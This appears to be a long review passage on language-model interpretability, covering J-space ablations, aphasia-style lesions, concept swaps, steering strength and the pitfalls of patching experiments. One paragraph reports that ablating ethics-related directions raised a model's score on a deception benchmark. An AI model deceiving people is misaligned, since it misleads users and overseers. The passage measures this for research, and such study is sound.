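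Two earlier results show something like a crossed pattern. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to name or avoid "France", and early ablation impaired only avoidance while late ablation impaired only naming. This is a double dissociation, but it separates naming a concept from withholding it, rather than reasoning from language ability. The late result is also unsurprising, because an edit that suppresses a word helps a model avoid that word.

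The other result comes from *JLence*, the laptop reproduction. In Gemma 2 9B, removing J-space directions hurt automatic tasks much less than removing random directions did, and hurt reasoning only slightly more, by under four points.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) proposed a test that keeps the type of task constant. It adapts a conditioning experiment in which a signal either overlaps with the event it predicts or comes a second or two before it. In the version for Claude, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between.

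In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion when the two words were further apart, but not when they were adjacent. The model always had to produce one word, so the form of the answer can't explain this difference, though it might explain the differences among the fourteen tasks. But completion across a longer gap is presumably also harder, so difficulty might still explain the result.

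### Damage aimed at language

The argument that reasoning and language ability are separable still lacks half its evidence, an edit that damages language but leaves reasoning intact. Researchers have damaged language ability in models for years, mostly to find out which information the models use.

An early example is *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), which studied BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Removing information about phrase boundaries had almost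 no effect, although probes could detect them easily.

BERT therefore relied on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information required removing more than two hundred directions, which may help explain why deleting ten concept directions from Claude harms its grammar so little. However, the experiment does not test for a double dissociation, because it measured only word prediction, which depends on both meaning and grammar.

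*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used a method from brain scanning. It measured how strongly each unit in 18 models responded to sentences and to strings of invented words, and labelled the units with the largest gap in favour of sentences as language-selective. Ablating 1% of units or fewer caused large losses on language tests when the units were language-selective, but not when they were chosen at random. Similar comparisons found units specialised for reasoning and social understanding in some models but not in others.

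The random control makes this better evidence of specialised language units than a general collapse would be. But sentences differ from invented words in both grammar and meaning, so the selected units may process either one. A full double dissociation would also require evidence that the damaged models still reason as well as before, which a loss on language tests can't provide.

Hanna and colleagues, whose work the background section introduced, compared circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to perform a task. They found little overlap between the circuits for formal and functional tasks, but the circuits for different formal tasks hardly overlapped either, so the first result alone doesn't show that formal and functional abilities are separate. Circuits for formal tasks were better at performing other formal tasks than functional ones, which is one sign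 of a common language mechanism.

Damage to different layers may also affect form and content separately. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who disturbed single layers of models that name pictures. Damage to early layers stopped the models from responding, damage to middle layers made them choose words with the wrong meaning, and damage to late layers made them invent words. These results are close to the crossed pattern, because the middle-layer errors are in content and the late-layer errors are in form, but naming a picture takes little reasoning.

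Line-breaking can be removed separately, since ablating the line-length dimensions in Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly changed its other predictions. However, line-breaking is a very different skill from grammar.

### Lesions modelled on aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* makes the most direct attempt to reproduce clinical language loss in language models. In people, brain damage can cause Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The study searched 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, for attention heads whose removal would produce either pattern.

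To recognise success, it trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. The speakers had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier had a separate class for "scrambles", meaning machine failures such as loops and stray brackets. The search then had three steps:

1. Silence each head in turn and rank the heads by how likely the classifier thinks it is that the resulting answer shows the target type of aphasia.
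2. Silence heads together, in that order, until this probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore every head that the lesion doesn't need to stay above 0.5.

The targets were Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target, and produced scrambled text in the rest. For a subset of the models, human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers. With 101 heads silenced, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me" instead of its fluent fairy tale, but its output still included a statement that it knew the story of Cinderella.

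This is weak evidence for the missing dissociation, in which knowledge stays intact while language is lost. Where an intact model answered "yes" when asked if it knew the story, the study accepted a lesioned version only if it also answered "yes". That answer is also a weak test of knowledge.

The study then tested the lesioned models on other tasks. The table shows medians by model family. The last column shows the probability of the correct answer as a share of its value before the lesion, calculated from the study's log-probabilities.

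| Model family | Signs of aphasia per answer, before and after | Short answers correct, out of 15 | Probability of the correct exam answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.8 → 2.6 | 8 | 79% |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.0 → 1.8 | 3 | 20% |
| Pythia | 0.0 → 2.0 | 4 | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.2 → 4.8 | 4.5 | 33% |

On the short-answer items, which tested comprehension and repetition, the median across all models fell from 8.5 correct to 4. The exam questions covered world history and global facts, and were scored by probability. This is a sensible way to test a model whose language is broken, because the model doesn't have to write a sentence. On this measure, the Llama and Qwen models lost a lot of factual knowledge along with their language. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models lost less, perhaps because they had little to begin with.

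The study did not test reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning survives when language is damaged, which is the evidence still missing for a double dissociation. The loss of factual knowledge suggests that these lesions would have damaged reasoning too.

The lesions are also less specific than their names. For each target type, the study computed a direction as the difference of means between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts, then ablated it to try to reverse the lesions. After this, 53 of the 54 answers no longer counted as the target type, but 52 of those 53 were scrambles, not normal speech. With each of three random directions instead, 50 or 51 answers no longer counted as the target type.

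The search makes this fragility likely because its third step leaves each lesion only just large enough to pass the threshold, so almost any further disturbance can push the answer into another class. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads. On prompts that the search hadn't used, they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. They damaged language in general and did not damage grammar and meaning separately.

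Steering was more specific. The study added the Broca or the Wernicke direction to intact models and asked two experts to label the answers. These are the results for prompts that had played no part in choosing the layer or the strength:

| Steered towards | At least one expert labelled it Broca's | At least one expert labelled it Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
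| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This crossed pattern between ungrammatical speech and fluent speech that makes little sense is the best evidence here that edits can damage form and content separately. It comes from two nearly parallel directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 in each model and task. However, the labels describe only the most obvious fault in an answer, so they don't establish that the content of a Broca-like answer was intact. Steering towards Broca's aphasia also often scrambled the output.

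The comparison with patients is also contested. The study cites Roll and colleagues, who found that the errors of damaged models don't resemble those of people with aphasia. The study uses the clinical types of aphasia only as labels for kinds of failure and doesn't claim that models have counterparts to the brain areas involved.

### Separating reasoning from recall

Researchers have also used edits to try to separate reasoning from memory. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected questions that call for reasoning and questions that call mainly for recall. They took the difference between the average activations on the two sets to get a direction that distinguished them. Steering models along this direction changed how well they solved reasoning problems, and the right amount of steering improved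 their performance.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited weights instead of activations in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is high for weight directions that help with many texts and low for those that store a single memorised passage, because the latter matter a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for others.

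Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature part of the models' weights, and the models largely stopped reciting memorised text. The models also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and find facts in a passage they were given. The researchers suggest that arithmetic and recall both depend on narrow, specialised weight directions, even when the model has not memorised the particular sum or fact.

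Neither study separates reasoning from fluency. A model that recites a poem and one that solves a puzzle may write equally well, and world knowledge and logic are both part of functional competence. Logic could therefore be separable from recall even if neither is separable from grammar.

The J-space ablation hurt both two-step reasoning and trivia, whereas the curvature edit hurt recall but not logic. The results for arithmetic also differed. In Claude, swapping an intermediate number changes the result of a calculation, much as swapping spider for ant changes the answer to a factual question, but the curvature edit hurt arithmetic along with recall. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that "reasoning" covers several abilities, and evidence that one of them is separable from language may not apply to the rest.

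### A workspace, or a lens that finds words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the ablation results with global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and has a small shared store that all of them can access. It is a theory of consciousness, but Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

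The researchers propose that the J-space is a store for intermediate results. The model puts a result there when its next use depends on the context, and bypasses the store when a practised routine is enough. This would explain why ablating the J-space harms reasoning, which depends on the store, but leaves grammar intact. The researchers concede that they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, and that they may need a more precise distinction than the one between flexible and automatic tasks.

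Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find the parallels striking but list several differences. The most important one for dissociation is that the J-space has no neurons of its own. It consists of directions across the same neurons that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts brain cells with long connections that are specialised for the workspace, which a stroke could in principle destroy. Removing the J-space filters out one signal and leaves the shared neurons in place. Even if this impaired reasoning and left language intact, it would not mean that the model has separate parts for the two.

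Dehaene and Naccache also thought that about 25 active concepts were too many for a workspace, since human working memory holds three or four items. In response, Anthropic's researchers found that the active words form only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. They also tested the theory's prediction that concepts compete for space, and found that holding a concept in mind made Claude moderately worse at arithmetic. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back through the same circuits. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, but Dehaene and Naccache allow that its successive layers, and the text it writes and rereads, may partly make up for this.

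The collection of invited commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues also includes one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
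- The stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

They think the evidence for the first claim is strong. For the second, they see encouraging signs, such as the attention heads that favour J-lens directions, but those heads' scores are averages and might reflect only fragments of the J-space. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might use largely unrelated sets of accessible representations. For the third, they point out that Anthropic's researchers themselves report no evidence of self-contained modules outside the J-space. Without such evidence, the results can't show that language is a separate module, even if language ability survives the ablation.

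Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, and argues that something like it almost has to exist, because a model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass must store the 7 somewhere between layers. But he gives no strong opinion on whether this space resembles a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into an interpretation made after seeing the results.

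The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel gives the most sceptical reading in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that most of the supposed workspace properties, including broadcasting, follow from defining the J-lens by its effect on future words. He adds that the older logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the line between the workspace and the final layers after seeing the data.

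Hoel also points to an early analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into three stretches of layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B found four or five overlapping bands, less cleanly separated than Claude's. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

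Hoel's argument about consciousness could also explain why grammar survives ablation. If the J-lens can find only what a single word can name, ablating J-lens directions will mostly remove nameable content. No single word stands for the agreement between a subject and its verb, so the edit may barely touch grammar. A reader commenting on Anthropic's summary similarly suggests that the tasks that survive may be those whose internal states don't correspond to single tokens, or those with more redundancy.

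One reply from Anthropic's researchers is that editing the J-space changes the model's answers, so the J-space doesn't just record decisions made elsewhere. This answers the claim that the J-space has no effect, but Hoel's objection is that the method selects directions for their effects. A better reply is that the researchers looked only for directions the model could put into words, and then found that it also reasons with them. The spider swap and the arithmetic check that didn't use the J-lens both support this.

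Their account also predicts that training a model on what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts it, since the same representations would serve both speech and silent reasoning. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and it behaved better in the same situations without the interruption. Ablating the directions for 63 ethics-related words then raised its score on a deception benchmark from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed part of the improvement. Nanda admires the technique but considers it weak evidence for the theory, since researchers with other ideas about how models work could have come up with the same experiment.

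One concern is that the lens finds words because it looks for words. Anthropic's researchers leave open whether their picture of the workspace is incomplete or words have a special status in a system that can only produce words. If words do have a special status, models that also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace, and checking for one would be a useful test.

Some evidence already suggests that the picture is incomplete. Anthropic's researchers found that, early in the middle band, certain SAE feature directions fit one of their own measures of a workspace direction better than J-lens directions did. Another reader of the summary reports an experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the reader inserted only the part of a concept that lay outside the J-space. The model never named the concept when asked, although the edit greatly raised the probability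 of the corresponding word. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences identified the concept almost every time.

If that result holds up, content with a clear meaning can influence a model from outside the J-space. Ablating only the J-space would then leave some of that content intact along with the model's grammar. The ablation would therefore separate what the model can readily report from what it can't, rather than reasoning from language.

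## When a swap fails or spoils the text

A swap that leaves the answer unchanged is hard to interpret, because the model may not use the concept for that answer, or it may use a representation of the concept that the edit didn't change. A changed answer can also be misleading if the text becomes incoherent or if the edit works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Weakly loaded concepts

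In Anthropic's test of one edit on many prompts, country swaps nearly always worked at ordinary strength and number-word swaps never did. A concept's loading in an unedited run predicted success well. Loading here is the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens direction, averaged over the token that names the concept and the token just before the answer. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

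The swap formula partly explains this, because a weak source produces a small edit regardless of how the model uses the concept. After many failed swaps, the new answer appeared below the top of the model's ranking, and doubling the swap's strength moved some of these answers to first place.

Anthropic's researchers offer two explanations for why number words load so weakly. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent each number along a direction that doesn't line up with the J-lens direction for the number's name. In the earlier arithmetic example, swapping a number redirected the answer only if the model had computed that number, not if it was in the prompt. The number words in the failed swaps were also in the prompt, so the model may handle numbers it reads differently from numbers it computes.

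Swapping a vector for "four" that was built without the J-lens would be a better test. If swapping that one vector changed the answers to all four kinds of question, the model would have a shared representation of the number that the J-lens misses. If each kind of question needed its own vector, the model would more likely handle small numbers in separate routines.

Weak loading may be common, because the J-lens selects directions by their effects rather than by how present they are in the activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction chosen this way may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in a model's activations. Pushing along a direction can therefore have a strong effect even if that direction is nearly absent from the activations the model produces by itself.

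### Names that take several tokens

A concept may also load weakly because its name takes more than one token. The J-lens has a direction for "black" but none for "blackmail" or "Tchaikovsky". Anthropic's researchers expect this to account for some of their failed swaps, and they built a second method, the template lens, to handle multi-token names.

For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just where the word would naturally come next. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last token. They then computed the word's direction at each layer:

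*t* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (word's average − average over all words)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how activations vary across all the passages. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for every word, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The resulting direction best separates contexts in which the model is about to output the word from those in which it isn't. Under idealised assumptions, it approximates the direction the J-lens would give.

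One prompt identified Tchaikovsky only by two of his ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and asked for his nationality. The model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" failed on both questions. In a test on 112 pairs of concepts, the two methods did about equally well on single-token names. On the 59 pairs with multi-token names, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often, while template swaps succeeded about as often as on single-token names.

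Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate concept. Passages that lead up to "Tchaikovsky" are probably often about Russia, so his template may already contain some "Russian". Swapping it in would then insert part of the answer. The depth comparison addressed this concern for ordinary J-lens swaps.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduced Concept Lens, a method that needs neither a word list nor hundreds of passages per word. The model reads a fixed text that tells it to remember a concept, such as "black hole", and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Concept Lens takes the activations on that unrelated sentence and subtracts what is usual at each position to get the concept's vector. It then finds the vector at the layer to be edited that, according to the J-lens, has the same average effect on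 the output as this one.

Averaging the J-lens directions of the fragments is inadequate because it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. In one test, the researchers split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the nearest match among 500 J-lens directions for whole words. Concept Lens found the right match for 98.0–99.8% of the words, compared with 23.4–66.8% for averaging.

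For the swap test, the researchers paired fill-in sentences that ask for the same relation but depend on different unstated concepts. One sentence, for example, describes a black hole without naming it, and the model should complete it with "event horizon". They removed one concept, added its partner's and checked which answers were among the model's ten most likely. They made 2,400 such swaps on each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. These are the lowest and highest results across the models for the version based on the J-lens:

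| Edit | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten | New answer in and old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 27.6–60.2% | 3.8–31.8% | 15.7–59.0% |
| Add the new concept only | 20.1–58.0% | 8.3–48.7% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Remove the old concept only | 3.9–5.4% | 30.0–43.2% | 1.0–1.7% |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 1.7–4.8% | 89.6–97.4% | 0.8–1.6% |

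A version based on the R-lens did slightly better, reaching at most 60.9% in the first column. The two middle rows show what each half of a swap contributes. Removing the old concept suppresses the old answer but almost never produces the new one, so general damage can't explain the successes. Most of the swap's effect comes from adding the new concept.

Anthropic's main tests required the answer to rank first, a much harder standard than reaching the top ten. The weakest results came from Qwen3.6-27B, on which Nanda's team also had trouble with swaps. Much smaller models did better, so size alone doesn't determine whether swaps work. The template lens scored only 1.4–9.8% on the strictest measure, but that comparison comes from a rival method's developers, who tested different models from Anthropic's.

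### Who did what to whom

The sentences "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a list of active J-lens directions can't distinguish them unless something else records who treated whom. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their readout may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.

The swap formula has the same limitation, since it has no term for a concept's role. At a token where "doctor" and "nurse" are equally strong, swapping them changes nothing, whichever of the two is acting. At the token for "doctor", the swap pushes the activation towards "nurse", and at the token for "nurse" it pushes the activation towards "doctor". Editing every token might therefore swap the two throughout the sentence, though an experimenter can choose which tokens to edit.

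Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space records roles at all. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, varying the grammar and word order so that position didn't give the role away. They then trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence to tell who was acting. Guessing would score 50%:

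| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of the same size as the J-space part | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The model evidently keeps this information, and almost none of it is in the J-space part. But the training data for these probes included the same pairs of people. On new pairs, all the probes scored below chance at this position, including those with access to the whole activation. The high scores therefore don't show that the models have one general direction for "the one acting".

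Next, Dawlah and colleagues fitted a direction for each person, meant to make the model name that person as the one acting. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing along it multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.6, and pushing the opposite way multiplied them by about 0.4. If the direction encoded a role, the push should also have changed how much the answer depended on who was really acting. It changed that dependence no more than a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a farmer. The push seems to have made the model more likely to give a particular name without changing its record of who did what.

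That conclusion is weak because a basic check failed. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" should at least have made the model more likely to answer "nurse", but in all three models it changed the probability of that answer by less than half a percentage point. The edits covered one token at one layer, whereas Anthropic's reasoning swaps cover every token across many layers. Such narrow edits may have been too weak to change the concept, let alone its role.

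Ablation had a different effect in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name, the model's accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, but it could still recall which person matched a professional clue. Removing a random set of directions had no such effect. The other two models showed no role-specific damage. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT had instruction training, which may or may not explain the difference. No one has tested whether a swap can exchange two roles without changing the concepts.

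### Edits too small to matter

Even an edit along the right direction can do nothing if the model absorbs small changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this by blending two activations, *A* and *B*, from different prompts:

blend = *A* + α(*B* − *A*)

Janiak and colleagues blended the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, and measured how far the model's final activation moved as the blend shifted from the first prompt to the second. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the final activation of a small Qwen2 model barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. With two prompts that had nearly the same meaning, it changed at a fairly steady rate. They concluded that activations lie in stable regions, within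 which small changes hardly affect the output, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment with blended countries, which helped to locate the middle band, used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and found the same kind of jump inside the model. For the most ambiguous blends, the J-space part of the activation about halfway through the model lay close to one country or the other in most trials, while the rest of the activation often still lay in between. An activation that simply reflected such a blend would lie midway between the two countries.

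Both experiments blended an input or an early activation, so they don't directly show how a model responds to a swap in the middle band. If similar boundaries exist there, a weak swap would do nothing and a slightly stronger one would change the answer abruptly. The extra successes at double strength are consistent with this but don't establish it. Scoring only the top answer can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because the top answer switches all at once even if the gap between the two scores closes steadily. Plotting that gap against α would show whether the model's response is abrupt.

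### Strength and broken text

Making an edit stronger may get it past such a boundary, but it also puts the writing at risk. The formula for the last layer shows why. The model rescales its final activation before computing token scores, and as α grows

norm(*h* + α*v*) → norm(*v*)

When the steering strength α is so large that the original activation *h* no longer affects the output, each word has the same probability at every position, whatever the text so far, and the output becomes repetitive or meaningless. Edits in earlier layers pass through more steps, but they can also override the context. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives theoretically how next-token probabilities change at intermediate values of α and uses the result to guide the choice of α.

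Most swap experiments score a single word, so the best measurements of this trade-off come from steering. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. A larger coefficient always produced a closer match to the intended kind. For five of the seven, the score for fluency and format stayed high at first, then fell at large coefficients. This suggests that there is often a useful range of strengths before the text deteriorates. The study that separated angle from length similarly found that most of the benefit came before the steepest rise in perplexity.

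The number of edited tokens also affects fluency. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random subset of tokens in Gemma 2 2B to make its text less toxic. Perplexity and the rate of repeated phrases rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Editing fewer tokens kept the text more fluent, but each edit had to be stronger to have the same effect. A swap at every token across many layers is at the end of this range where fluency suffers most.

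Some side effects change the length of a response rather than its grammar. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. Two methods that moved the activations less did not lengthen responses, and neither did steering towards honesty with a fixed coefficient.

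Common fluency tests can miss damage to the text. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B became incoherent sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one. Perplexity only partly reflected this difference, and an instruction-following benchmark missed the early stages of the collapse. An edited model may therefore pass a standard test even though its longer answers no longer make sense.

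The size of the cost varies a great deal between studies:

| Study | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) | Coherence | About 88, using prompts instead | 49.3 |
| *What Can We Actually Steer?* | Relevance to the topic | 78.6 and 82.4, using two kinds of prompt | 44.0 |
| *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) | Fluency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

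In the 2025 study, steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes specific knowledge. In the 2026 study, a judge model was told to rate the quality of the writing and ignore the content, which avoids marking down a well-written answer for its strange subject. The small loss in quality is therefore good evidence that steering doesn't have to ruin the prose. The two studies used different models, steering strengths and scales, and neither tested swaps.

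### The right answer by the wrong route

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted answer without touching the representation the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch along a single direction *v* of length 1. Let *h*₁ be the activation from the source prompt and *h*₂ the one to be edited:

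*h*₂′ = *h*₂ + [*v* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂)] *v*

Now suppose that *v* is an even mix of two directions at right angles, *v* = (*p* + *q*)/√2. The two prompts give different values along *p*, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do respond to *q*, but both prompts give it the same value, so it normally plays no role in telling them apart. If the activations differ by *D* along *p*, the patch adds

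(*D*/2)*p* + (*D*/2)*q*

The change along *p* has no effect, and the change along *q* alters the answer. The direction *v* seems to carry the concept because the value along it differs between the prompts and patching it changes the output as predicted, but the model never used *q* for this purpose.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where the model must choose between two names in a sentence. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found another direction for the same information that passed further tests of how the model used it. The problem is most likely to occur inside an MLP block, because its hidden layer has many directions that the output matrix cancels. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less likely when patching the residual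 stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but said the examples had moved the field forward.

Later work supports the concern about training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, started from a puzzle in published results, where patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching all of it. To a first approximation, if one splits an activation into parts at right angles,

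effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

Copying part of an activation can therefore move the output further than copying all of it only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, for example, copying a single learned direction moved its answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. By this formula, the rest of the activation must have moved the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of the whole.

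The excess came mostly from how the researchers had trained the directions. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally offset. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not in itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

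J-lens directions avoid part of this problem. They aren't trained on the outcome of a swap, and a direction that has no effect on later layers has little influence on the average derivatives used to compute them. But the J-lens does select for strong effects, so one of its directions could still be like *q*, able to change an answer without normally carrying the concept. Loading also helps in judging successful swaps, because a success is more convincing if the source concept was clearly present beforehand and should arouse suspicion if there was almost no loading.

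### When later layers push back

Compensation can produce the opposite error, making an important concept look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated for part of the lost effect. Some of this compensation comes from rescaling, because removing one component's output can shrink the activation, and the final normalisation then magnifies what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this rescaling recovers around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied widely.

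Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation needs no special repair mechanism. In each of the four models they studied judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other neurons, which the researchers call counterweights, opposed that verdict even in the unedited model. As the researchers weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened too, which looks like repair.

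They describe the contribution of each downstream neuron or direction as a straight line:

contribution = *b* + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the researchers have removed the main signal, and −1 when they have replaced it with the signal for the opposite verdict. The constant *b* doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded clearly to the main signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between.

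In the formula, ablation takes λ from 1 to 0, but exchanging the signal takes it from 1 to −1, so a counterweight shifts twice as far in favour of the original answer. It may therefore oppose a swap more strongly than an ablation of the same concept. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood and tested mainly one task, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The steady response also differs from the jumps between stable regions, perhaps because these edits changed only one or two neurons and stayed within the model's normal range.

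### What to ask of a reported swap

A reader can check most of these problems from a well-written report of the experiment:

- **The prediction.** The researchers should have named the new answer in advance and should say whether it had to come first or only reach the top five or ten.
- **The loading.** They should report how strongly the source concept was present before the edit, and give success rates by category. An overall rate of 40% can conceal near-perfect results for countries and none for numbers.
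- **A basic check of the edit.** If swapping "doctor" for "nurse" doesn't even change which word the model reports, a failure on a harder question says nothing about reasoning.
- **The controls.** A random direction is not enough. Better controls are a related concept, an edit that disturbs unrelated text equally, and versions that only add or only remove.
- **The whole activation.** Copying the entire activation from a prompt about the new concept shows how much of a change to expect. If the swap has a larger effect than this, the researchers need to explain the excess.
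- **The choice of strength.** They should choose α, the layers and the tokens on one set of prompts and report results on another, with a curve that shows weaker and stronger edits.
- **The writing.** They should test long answers at the same strength that changed the conclusion, and check coherence, repetition and length as well as perplexity.
- **Unrelated questions.** Swapping France for China should not change the capital of Germany, as it did in one small model.
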